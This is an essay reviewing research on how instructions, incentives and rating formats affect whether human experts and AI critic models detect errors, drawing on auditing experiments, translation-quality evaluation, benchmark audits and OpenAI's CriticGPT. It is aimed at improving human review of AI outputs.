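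The participants were 226 American college students, who did not know that the experiment had anything to do with auditing. INCP's *Auditor rotation may actually inhibit skepticism*, a reprint of a *CFO* magazine article, describes the game they played. In each of 20 rounds, a student acting as manager chose aggressive or conservative reporting and told a partner which they had chosen, but could lie. The partner, acting as auditor, then chose a low-effort or high-effort audit. A low-effort audit paid well if the manager had reported conservatively and badly if not. Half of the auditors assessed the manager's honesty, and the other half assessed the manager's dishonesty. Half of the pairs stayed together for all 20 rounds, while the other students changed partners after every round, like companies that are legally required to rotate auditors.

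| | Honesty question | Dishonesty question |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner: low-effort audits | 64% | 54% |
| Same partner: aggressive reporting with a low-effort audit | 33% | 25% |
| New partner each round: low-effort audits | 53% | 64% |
| New partner each round: aggressive reporting with a low-effort audit | 23% | 38% |

With a constant partner, asking about dishonesty made students more careful and reduced the share of rounds in which aggressive reporting met a low-effort audit. With a new partner each round, both effects reversed. (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2024) published a one-page correction to the paper. The figures in the table are those that INCP's article gave in 2015.)

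In *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey explain the reversal by how easily people can think of reasons to suspect or trust a partner. Someone who knows the partner well remembers suspicious behaviour when asked about dishonesty, and so checks more, but remembers honest behaviour when asked about honesty, and so checks less. Someone facing a stranger can think of few reasons to believe either possibility, so a question about dishonesty makes them less suspicious and they check less, while a question about honesty makes them less trusting and they check more.

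The same might happen when a brief includes the question "How likely is this proof to be wrong?" A mathematician who has graded hundreds of proofs by one model knows how it tends to fail and may find the question useful. A newcomer who can't think of a specific reason to doubt the proof may take that as a sign that it is sound. If so, an instruction to look for flaws would work better with a description of the model's usual mistakes, as the experiment with the deception cue also suggests.

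The evidence for this is indirect, because the students had no professional training and were trying to outguess a partner who, unlike the author of a finished proof, could respond to their choices. The experiment also measured effort and how well it matched the manager's choice, not the ability to tell honest reports from dishonest ones. Still, few experiments change only the question, and this one shows that asking about flaws does not always make people more careful.

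### Prompts and personality scores

Some international audit firms have tried to increase skepticism through training. They give junior staff the Hurtt questionnaire, tell them their score, and urge those with low scores to be more skeptical. In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey separated the score from the urging. After completing the questionnaire, participants received their score, a prompt to be more skeptical, both or neither.

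A week after the questionnaire, each participant examined two simulated "confirmation exceptions". Auditors ask a company's customers to confirm how much they owe, and an exception is a reply that does not match the company's records. Some exceptions have an innocent explanation, such as a payment still in the post, while others point to an error or fraud.

The full training practice increased checking and made judgements more accurate than in the control group, but its two parts worked differently:

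| | Amount of checking | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Personality score alone | Increased | No improvement |
| Prompt to be more skeptical alone | No change | Improved |

The questionnaire did not predict how skeptically participants behaved, so some of them may have received scores that described them inaccurately. This also casts some doubt on the scale that Quadackers and colleagues used to represent neutral skepticism. If that scale does not measure skepticism well, its poor performance compared with the measure of distrust is little evidence about the value of a neutral attitude.

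The prompt result is the most favourable evidence from auditing for a general call to be skeptical. Unlike the deception cue, the prompt apparently gave no specific sign to look for, yet it improved judgements without creating more work. Perhaps participants thought harder about the evidence they already had. But two exceptions per person are too few to measure individual hit and false-alarm rates. Also, a discrepancy in the records had already shown participants where something might be wrong. Reviewers of a long proof have to find that place themselves, so a general prompt may help them less.

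### Rewards, penalties and needless checks

An employer can also influence how readily people investigate by changing how it pays them. To test this, Hong and Shields gave all participants the same instructions about what to look for, but described the same payment to some as a possible reward and to others as a possible penalty.

Participants inspected 100 bags of coloured balls, all labelled as cooling bags for physical therapy, although 49 were heating bags. A wrong label stood for a misstatement in a company's accounts. Each ball had a 60% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being white in a heating bag, and the reverse in a cooling bag. More red balls therefore made a wrong label more likely, but never certain. For each bag, participants estimated the chance that the label was wrong and decided whether to request a test that would show whether it was.

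In the reward group, participants earned two dollars plus a bonus of two dollars if at least two-thirds of their decisions were correct. In the penalty group, they earned four dollars and lost two if more than a third were incorrect, so the same performance earned the same amount in both groups. A decision was correct if the participant tested a wrongly labelled bag or left a correctly labelled one untested.

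| | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bags tested | 50.1% | 54.7% |
| Hit rate | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 33.8% | 39.4% |
| Correct decisions | 66.6% | 65.6% |
| d′ | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| c | −0.01 | −0.16 |

Participants in the reward group tested more bags, and most of the extra tests were on correctly labeled bags. The rise in false alarms was statistically reliable, but the rise in hits was not, and overall accuracy did not improve. The two groups expressed similar concern about missing wrong labels and about testing bags needlessly, so participants were probably unaware that the description of their pay had affected them.

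Hong and Shields conclude that the reward frame did not improve detection of misstatements. That is slightly too strong, because a lower criterion should produce some extra hits. If the reward frame lowered the criterion just enough to cause the observed rise in false alarms, the equal-variance model predicts a hit rate of about 72%, close to the 71% observed. The figures therefore fit a change in criterion alone, with a small rise in hits and a larger rise in false alarms.

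The effect was small, and the analysis excluded 20 of the 196 participants because their estimates contradicted their decisions. With everyone included, the difference in false alarms was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). The participants were online workers, not auditors. Hong and Shields argue that auditors would respond similarly because the effect seems to be automatic, but auditors' professional habits might counteract it, and this experiment didn't test that.

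The main lesson for expert re-grading is that an experiment on instructions needs the same payment, described in the same words, in both groups. If reviewers told to find errors also received a bonus for each one, while reviewers told to judge overall quality received a flat fee, the bonus alone could make the first group report more errors.

### When justified doubt finds nothing

Auditors also learn from what happens after they raise a doubt. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 audit seniors at two large firms, all of whom had evaluated staff before, to evaluate a fictional junior auditor.

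Sam had noticed that a sporting goods division's accounts showed revenue growth of about 7%, even though its workforce and production space had both shrunk by about 20%. Sam investigated, went over budget, and found that the division had moved some of its operations overseas. In one version of the story, the move explained the mismatch and the accounts were correct. In the other, the overseas operation was recording revenue too early, which was a significant misstatement. Sam had seen the same evidence and made the same decision to investigate in both versions.

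The seniors rated Sam from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations), giving an average of 3.26 when the investigation found a misstatement and 1.65 when it did not. An earlier experiment in 2016 with 96 seniors had produced almost the same averages, 3.18 and 1.69. Psychologists call it an outcome effect when knowing the result influences how people evaluate a decision made without that knowledge.

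Brazel and colleagues say that the seniors "penalize" skepticism that finds nothing. Sam's rating was still favourable, since zero meant that Sam had met expectations. But Sam received about half as much credit for the same sensible decision, and a junior auditor competing for promotion might well regard that as a penalty.

The effect is hard to remove. In the 2019 experiment, some seniors saw a note in the budget file explaining why the figures had required extra work. They were more likely to regard the overspending as a normal cost of the audit, but they did not rate Sam reliably higher. In the 2016 experiment, it made little difference whether Sam had consulted the supervisor beforehand. Supervisors differ, however. According to North Carolina State University, later research examined 19 possible influences on whether supervisors reward appropriate skepticism and found three with a strong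 association, including the ability to suspend judgement.

Hobson and colleagues think experiences like Sam's explain why their veterans missed so many frauds without the cue. In their view, auditors learn over a career that raising suspicion strains budgets and client relations, and rarely brings a reward. The researchers cite a 1999 study by Shaub and Lawrence which suggests that auditors become more reluctant to act on their doubts as they gain experience. This explanation fits the low false-alarm rate of the auditors without the cue, but the experiment did not test it directly.

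### Overruled flags in expert review

An expert reviewer is in Sam's position whenever a second expert or the developer overrules a reported flaw. If overruled flags count against reviewers, they have a reason to raise their criterion for reporting a flaw, whatever their instructions. Misses seldom count against them as much, because there is usually no reason to re-examine an output that an expert has passed.

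The effect could be large. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and that a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5. If the reviewer considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, then at the best criterion they would detect about 86 flawed outputs and wrongly report about 38 sound ones. If an overruled flag feels twice as bad as a miss, the reviewer's best criterion rises, and the figures fall to about 52 and 13. The developer would lose 34 correct reports and avoid 25 false alarms, even though the brief was the same.

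Some overruled flags are also correct, because a judge who finds nothing can miss an error, as often happened in the Open Proof Corpus. A developer who always sided with that judge would discourage the more careful reviewer. Other flags are mistaken but reasonable, like the objection to the formula with the missing overbar.

Ignoring overruled flags altogether would be a mistake, because developers still need to know when a reviewer raises too many false alarms. It is fairer to judge a flag by whether the evidence available at the time justified the doubt. The experiments with Sam suggest that a written explanation is not enough to make evaluators do this once they know the outcome. It would probably be better for someone to assess the reasoning behind a flag before learning whether the flaw was real. Sending some of the outputs that reviewers passed to a second expert would also help, because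 reviewers would then learn about their misses as well as their false alarms.

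## Marking errors versus rating overall quality in model outputs

Researchers usually ask reviewers of language model outputs either to mark individual errors or to score the whole output. These tasks differ in much the same way as instructions to look for flaws and instructions to judge overall quality.

No randomised comparison of the two instructions is available, and the nearest experiments varied something else. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and varied whether the label attributed the score to a person or an AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in AI-written plans and varied the exercise that prompted people to think critically about them. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM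 Error Detection* (2026) comes closer in its wording, but its reviewers were language models. Some had to say whether a text contained grammatical errors, while others were told that it did and had to list them all.

### Overall scores and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues collected error marks and overall scores for the same 900 texts, which were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. They used a regression to estimate how much each of ten error types lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, too few to show whether raters cared about them.

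The low weight for factual errors has at least three possible explanations. People who gave overall scores may not have noticed the errors, or they may have noticed them and cared little. The error marks may also have been unreliable, which would lower the weight because a regression underestimates the effect of anything measured with a lot of noise. Annotators agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), so unreliable marks probably account for part of the result.

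Overall impressions influenced annotators' answers even when they were asked to find errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written for a different request. These were irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect them to contain more false statements or self-contradictions. Annotators nevertheless reported both problems more often in them. The researchers suspect that people quickly decided a response was bad and then assumed it contained errors. Asking reviewers to find errors may therefore produce extra false alarms on outputs that are disappointing for some other reason.

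### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, most of all in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts.

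This pattern suggests that people needed less evidence to fault a hesitant text than a confident one. It doesn't prove this, because the published rates don't separate correctly flagged errors from false alarms. The result matters for choosing what to ask reviewers because these annotators were asked directly whether each response was factually incorrect. More assertive texts also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so neither format protected raters from the influence of tone. The experiment doesn't show which format was more vulnerable.

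Later work with better-educated evaluators provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, three academic researchers accepted well-formed wrong answers. In the last round, they had to report errors in answers to misleading questions, some about things that did not exist. One model described the outcomes of an invented AI summit in Brussels and cited credible references on related topics. Over the three rounds, the researchers often confused correctness with relevance or source quality.

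Error marks can also be wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a check of 108 marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task, in which only 45.3% of the marks were judged correct. A longer list of errors is therefore not necessarily a better one, though this figure is not a false-alarm rate.

### Machine translation: the rater and the format

Translation researchers have the most experience with both formats. In 2017, WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, began ranking them by scores from 0 to 100. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) proposed that professional translators mark errors instead of giving these scores, using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

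In their version of MQM, translators mark every error in a segment (usually a sentence), up to five, and give each one a category and a severity. A formula, rather than the translator, scores the segment by adding 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points. A lower total is better.

Freitag and colleagues also had professional translators and crowdworkers give the same translations an overall score from 0 to 6. Comparing the professionals' overall scores with their error marks shows the effect of the format, and comparing them with the crowdworkers' scores shows the effect of the raters. Each language pair had ten translation sources, including human translators, which gives 45 comparisons between sources. The table uses the published rankings to show in how many of these the overall scores ranked the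 two sources in the opposite order to the professionals' error marks.

| Raters and format | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, overall score | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Crowdworkers, overall score | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Original WMT scores | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

(The professionals' overall scores tied two Chinese-to-English systems. WMT had not scored one of the human translations from Chinese.)

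The rankings therefore changed mainly because professionals replaced other raters, rather than because of the switch from overall scores to error marks. Some of the crowdworkers' disagreement is probably noise, since each segment had only one crowdworker rating but three professional ratings.

One of the German translations shows what the professionals contributed. A linguist had paraphrased an existing human translation as freely as possible, so it was correct but far from literal. It ranked last of the ten in the original WMT ratings and fifth in the crowdworkers' ratings. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, whether they gave overall scores or marked errors. Freitag and colleagues argue that having to mark the exact error helps raters avoid penalising free translations. That is plausible, but here the professionals avoided doing so even when they gave only overall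 scores.

Freitag and colleagues also argue that error marks separate similar systems better than overall scores do. In their example, two Chinese-to-English systems differed by only 0.04 in overall score but by more in MQM score. But the two scales have different ranges. The gap was about 29% of the range among machine systems on the overall scale and 35% on the MQM scale, so the advantage was small in this case.

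The two formats agreed much less on single segments, where the rank correlation was about 0.5, than on whole systems. Segment-level agreement matters more for expert re-grading, because a developer needs a verdict on each output and individual mistakes do not average out. Some of the disagreement may come from the translators rather than the formats, since different translators used each format and translators vary even with the same instructions. Among the six who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest gave 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient.

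### Errors that lower the score without a mark

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two formats. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, without a category, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared ESA with MQM on English-to-German translations from 13 sources. They used an earlier, independent set of MQM marks as the standard.

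| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sources in the same order as the standard | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Rank correlation with the standard, single segments | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Typical time per paragraph | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Planted error lowered the score | 86% | 78% |
| Annotator marked the planted error | 56% | 76% |

ESA matched MQM's ranking in about a third less time, and its annotators cost less because they did not need MQM training. Overall scores alone, from an earlier WMT campaign, ranked the sources less accurately, but for single segments they agreed with the standard about as well as the new MQM marks did (0.21 against 0.19). The standard consists of error marks, which should favour MQM. Different people produced the overall scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

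Error lists can omit errors that annotators noticed. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators usually scored the damaged version lower than the original, but marked the nonsense in only 56% of cases. Some of the lower scores were due to chance, since two scores for the same segment would differ anyway. If chance lowered the score in half of the cases where annotators overlooked the nonsense, they noticed it in about 72% of all cases, still more than they marked.

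Under MQM, annotators can lower the score only by marking an error, so the two figures are nearly equal. This rule may partly explain why MQM annotators marked more of the planted errors, although they also had more training. Reviewers asked to find flaws might likewise report them more completely if only the errors they listed counted against an output.

However, reporting an error takes effort, which can lead reviewers to report fewer of them. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type a corrected value whenever they flagged an AI error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying a bonus made no meaningful difference. Requiring reviewers to explain every flaw in writing could therefore lower the hit rate, especially for small errors that seem hardly worth the trouble.

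The number of marks also depends heavily on the annotators. Professionals in the earlier MQM campaign marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment, while those hired by Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53 in the same translations. Differences in software and presentation order may have contributed, but Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the annotators. Experts given nearly the same instructions to find errors can evidently differ widely on which errors are worth reporting.

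WMT has since adopted ESA as its main method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of 60 systems in which professional annotators used MQM for two of the human-judged language pairs and ESA for the rest. For 2026, WMT chose a contrastive version of ESA, in which annotators compare competing translations (WMT, 2026). The resulting dataset contains 561,481 error marks on 102,060 items, according to *In the Blind* (2026). These campaigns show that error marking is practical on a large scale, but they do not show how it affects hits or false alarms, because everyone working on a language pair uses the same method.

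### What a second pass finds

Even experts who mark errors for a living miss many on a first reading. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review finished sets of error marks without knowing where they came from. When the marks were their own, the translators deleted about a tenth of them and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. If their second judgement was always right, the first pass had caught at most about 75% of the errors for Chinese to English and 69% for English to German.

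Some of the marks added in a second pass may have been false alarms. Two translators agreed more closely on where the errors were after that pass, but this could be because both had marked more text. They also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, which is stronger evidence that many of the added marks identified real errors.

Human annotators' agreement on where errors occur remains low in absolute terms. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the overlap between their marks was at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who treats one expert's list of errors as the standard would therefore penalise other experts for many differences that may not be mistakes.

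Riley and colleagues also tested whether translators would reject false error reports. They added marks for major errors to short, randomly chosen passages in which none of three earlier annotators had found anything wrong. The translators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few translators accounted for many of the marks kept, including one who kept 79%, while the median translator kept 9% or 14%, depending on the language pair. The test used only one document per language pair, but it suggests that an expert's acceptance of a reported error is weak evidence that the error is real if that expert seldom rejects such reports.

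### Flagging a wrong judgement and changing a score

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured error reports and overall scores separately, with both planted errors and controls. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, with a warning that it could be wrong and that they should verify its judgements rather than copy them. They rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5 and could change their own rating.

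Dong and colleagues altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points and counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as catching an error. The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the 80 judgements that were close to the reference score. Under the equal-variance model, these rates give a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72, so the experts had some ability to detect errors but were reluctant to report them. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

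Although the false-alarm rate was low, about four in ten expert rejections were wrong, so a developer who removed every rejected AI judgement would also discard good ones.

The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI judgement. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating. But an expert who has already given a sensible rating has no reason to change it after rejecting a wrong one, so the low revision rate after planted errors does not by itself show a failure to act.

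Lists of flagged errors and overall ratings contain different information. An unchanged rating could come from an expert who rejected the AI's judgement, one who accepted it because it matched their own, or one who paid it little attention. Researchers who collect only final ratings cannot distinguish these cases and would underestimate how many errors the experts noticed. A list of flagged errors, however, does not show how much each one matters to the overall rating.

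One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which is a weakness, but detection was almost the same when Dong and colleagues used only the experts' original ratings as the reference. A more important limit for expert re-grading is that the experts were reviewing short scores with reasons, which they could compare with ratings they had already made. A reviewer of a long proof usually has no answer of their own to compare it with.

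### Two error rates for one test

Audits of test sets show how experts behave outside experiments. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a set of 2,500 difficult questions for testing AI models, with answers by specialists from many fields. The creators accepted a question only after checking that leading models could not answer it. This filter also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

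Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions against a rubric and suggested improvements. Their main task was to help contributors write precise, high-quality questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later asked biologists and chemists to check the answers and the reasoning behind them against published research, with help from AI analysis. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives their result as 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. In response, the test's creators checked a health-focused subset and reported 18%.

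The original reviewers may well have missed these errors partly because nobody told them to look for any. But the FutureHouse experts also had different amounts of time, different tools and probably different expectations, since they began their audit after finding some of the questions puzzling. The FutureHouse experts judged only questions that the original reviewers had passed, so their results do not show how many errors the original reviewers caught.

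Counting the same expert reviews differently accounts for seven of the 11 points between 18% and 29%. The creators noted that their figure would rise from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to fault a question.

Suppose three experts independently review each output, each with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If one objection is enough to fault an output, the panel faults 94% of flawed outputs and 14% of sound ones. If at least two experts must object, the figures fall to 65% and less than 1%. The way a developer combines verdicts can therefore matter as much as the instruction, and two audits that combine them differently are not comparable even if their experts received the same instruction.

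### Human-written patches as controls

Unlike the exam audits, reviews of AI-written code can draw on human work that had already passed review. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests grade the fixes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

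The maintainers were asked to review patches as they normally would, although they could not run the usual automated checks. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and when they requested changes, they gave their main reason: the patch did not work, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. These instructions asked for both an overall verdict and a limited search for flaws.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches. If all 47 count as clean controls, the false-alarm rate was 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 46%. But a project's acceptance of a patch years ago does not prove that the patch had no flaws, and standards may have risen since. The maintainers also rated about 85% of the human patches, including most of those they rejected, as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. If only patches rated below that level counted as false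 alarms, the rate would fall to 15%.

METR used the human patches to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR divides this by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches, and reports 50%. With this correction, it estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the automated tests. The correction is a clear improvement, because readers of the raw figures would blame the AI for rejections that human work also receives.

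However, dividing by 68% gives the true share of acceptable patches only if maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% were acceptable, not 50%. METR has some evidence that maintainers rarely accept bad patches. They also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. But bugs that the tests can detect are probably easier to notice than bugs that the tests miss, and METR didn't plant any bugs that the tests would miss.

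Braz and colleagues planted subtle flaws in the code they gave reviewers but included no sound versions, so their experiments measured hits but not false alarms. METR's study has the opposite gap. Combining the hit rate from one with the false-alarm rate from the other would not show how a security brief affects reviewers' ability to tell flawed code from sound code, because the studies used different code, reviewers and definitions of a flaw. Every maintainer in METR's study also had the same brief, so the results can't show how many of the rejected human patches they would have accepted under a different one.

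## Reviewers and AI critics assigned to find fault

A developer can assign someone to attack an AI's output, rather than only telling a reviewer to look for errors. Committees sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option regardless of their own view, and AI developers have built models whose only task is to criticise other models' work. Experiments on devil's advocates mostly measured how the rest of the group thinks, while those on AI critics counted the planted errors the critics found and, in some cases, the errors they invented.

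### People assigned to disagree

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned critics with sincere ones. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), an extract from her book, describes an experiment in which participants discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Participants who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held.

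A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) varied whether the devil's advocate's real opinion was unknown to participants, known to match the assigned position, or known to oppose it. A sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than a devil's advocate in any of these three conditions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop group members from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

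Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She prefers one investment firm's practice of having someone spend several days writing the case against a purchase the firm has already decided on, and then answer questions about it. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the work put into the role may matter more than the role itself. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a planning task and compared devil's advocates with dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for a rival plan. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer.

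None of this is strong evidence about expert re-grading. The experiments measured how dissent affected the people who heard it, but a mathematician checking a proof alone has nobody to persuade. A reversed inequality is also an error whether or not the person who reports it is sincere. The findings matter more for panels, where experts who know that one member was told to object may take that member's objections less seriously.

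AI researchers have proposed supervising models through debate, in which two debaters defend different answers and a judge chooses between them. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), most debate experiments have used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read, and judges were more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive.

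A debate judge who must choose between a right and a wrong answer gets either both correct or both wrong, so debate doesn't produce separate hit and false-alarm rates. The judge also doesn't need a criterion for reporting a flaw, only a decision about which answer looks worse. Under the equal-variance model, a judge with a d′ of 1.5 would choose correctly about 86% of the time. The cautious reviewer in the earlier worked example has the same d′ but catches only half of the flawed outputs, because they see one output at a time and need a good deal of evidence before reporting a flaw. High accuracy in debates therefore doesn't show how many errors the same judges would report in ordinary review.

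### Critics trained on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are now old. Training had four main steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
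2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed any serious problem, or contained a trivial complaint (a "nitpick") or an invented bug.
3. A second model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to score well with that second model.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT, when the latter was prompted to criticise, both caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely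 outperform the models.

The researchers also trained models to give a single verdict on whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, which is close to a holistic judgement. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So asking for specific errors can bring out knowledge that an overall verdict misses. But this figure covers only the overall verdict's worst failures, so it doesn't show which method is better in general.

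CriticGPT also raised false alarms. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files in a folder such as "/safedir2". CriticGPT flagged this security hole, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the task required nothing more. Models nitpicked and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than human reviewers did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT.

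### More bugs found, more bugs invented

Critiques with more comments were more likely to catch a given bug, and also more likely to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this balance without retraining the critic. The procedure makes the model quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and generates four versions of the critique. It keeps the two that the rating model scores highest, adds a further comment to each in four different ways, and repeats this until it has produced 28 critiques in total. It then selects the critique with the highest value of

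predicted rating + length setting × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0 and one with five comments has a predicted rating of 0.7. With a length setting of 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the procedure selects the short critique. With a setting of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so it selects the long one. The four settings in the experiment produced critiques that averaged two, three, four and five comments.

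Raising the length setting produced more comprehensive critiques but also more false or trivial complaints, much as lowering a reviewer's criterion for reporting an error would. The results for the four settings form a curve similar to an ROC curve. McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve would be best for training a model. The best point depends on what happens to a false report, as it does in expert review.

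These results don't include a false-alarm rate in the sense used here, because the code in the main evaluations always contained a known bug. The nitpick counts are also less reliable than the counts of bugs caught, because contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on whether it contained a nitpick.

### Contractors working with a critic

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. The results below compare the three kinds of reviewer on bugs that people had previously found in ChatGPT's code.

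| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | Between the other two |

The teams did better than any setting of the search procedure could on its own, since they covered about as many problems as the critic with fewer false reports. They covered more problems than contractors working alone but also made more false reports, so it's unclear how much better they were at telling real problems from false ones.

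Overall ratings did not reflect the teams' advantage over the critic. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60% of comparisons and preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' in 63%, a difference within the margin of error. People who judge a review by its overall helpfulness may give little weight to a few invented bugs, even when told to favour accuracy.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater re-examined "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

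The gap between 24% and 6% has at least three possible causes. The critic may have picked out worse answers, its comments may have helped people see errors they would have missed, or the comments may have led people to mark down good answers. The experiment can't separate these causes because no group re-examined the answers the critic selected without seeing its comments. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was too small to matter much or not real, so a developer who accepted every report would have rejected many good answers.

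In a more direct test, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose the correct solution to a difficult programming problem. The contractors saw two solutions, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code. The critic was an early one without the search procedure, and it often missed the bugs itself. Still, the result shows that plausible criticisms don't necessarily lead to better verdicts.

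### Checking whether the reported errors are real

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) tested how well 12 models detected errors in 900 answers that experts had checked. The best models of the time missed many errors, and open-source models often gave faulty reasons even when they correctly said that an answer contained an error.

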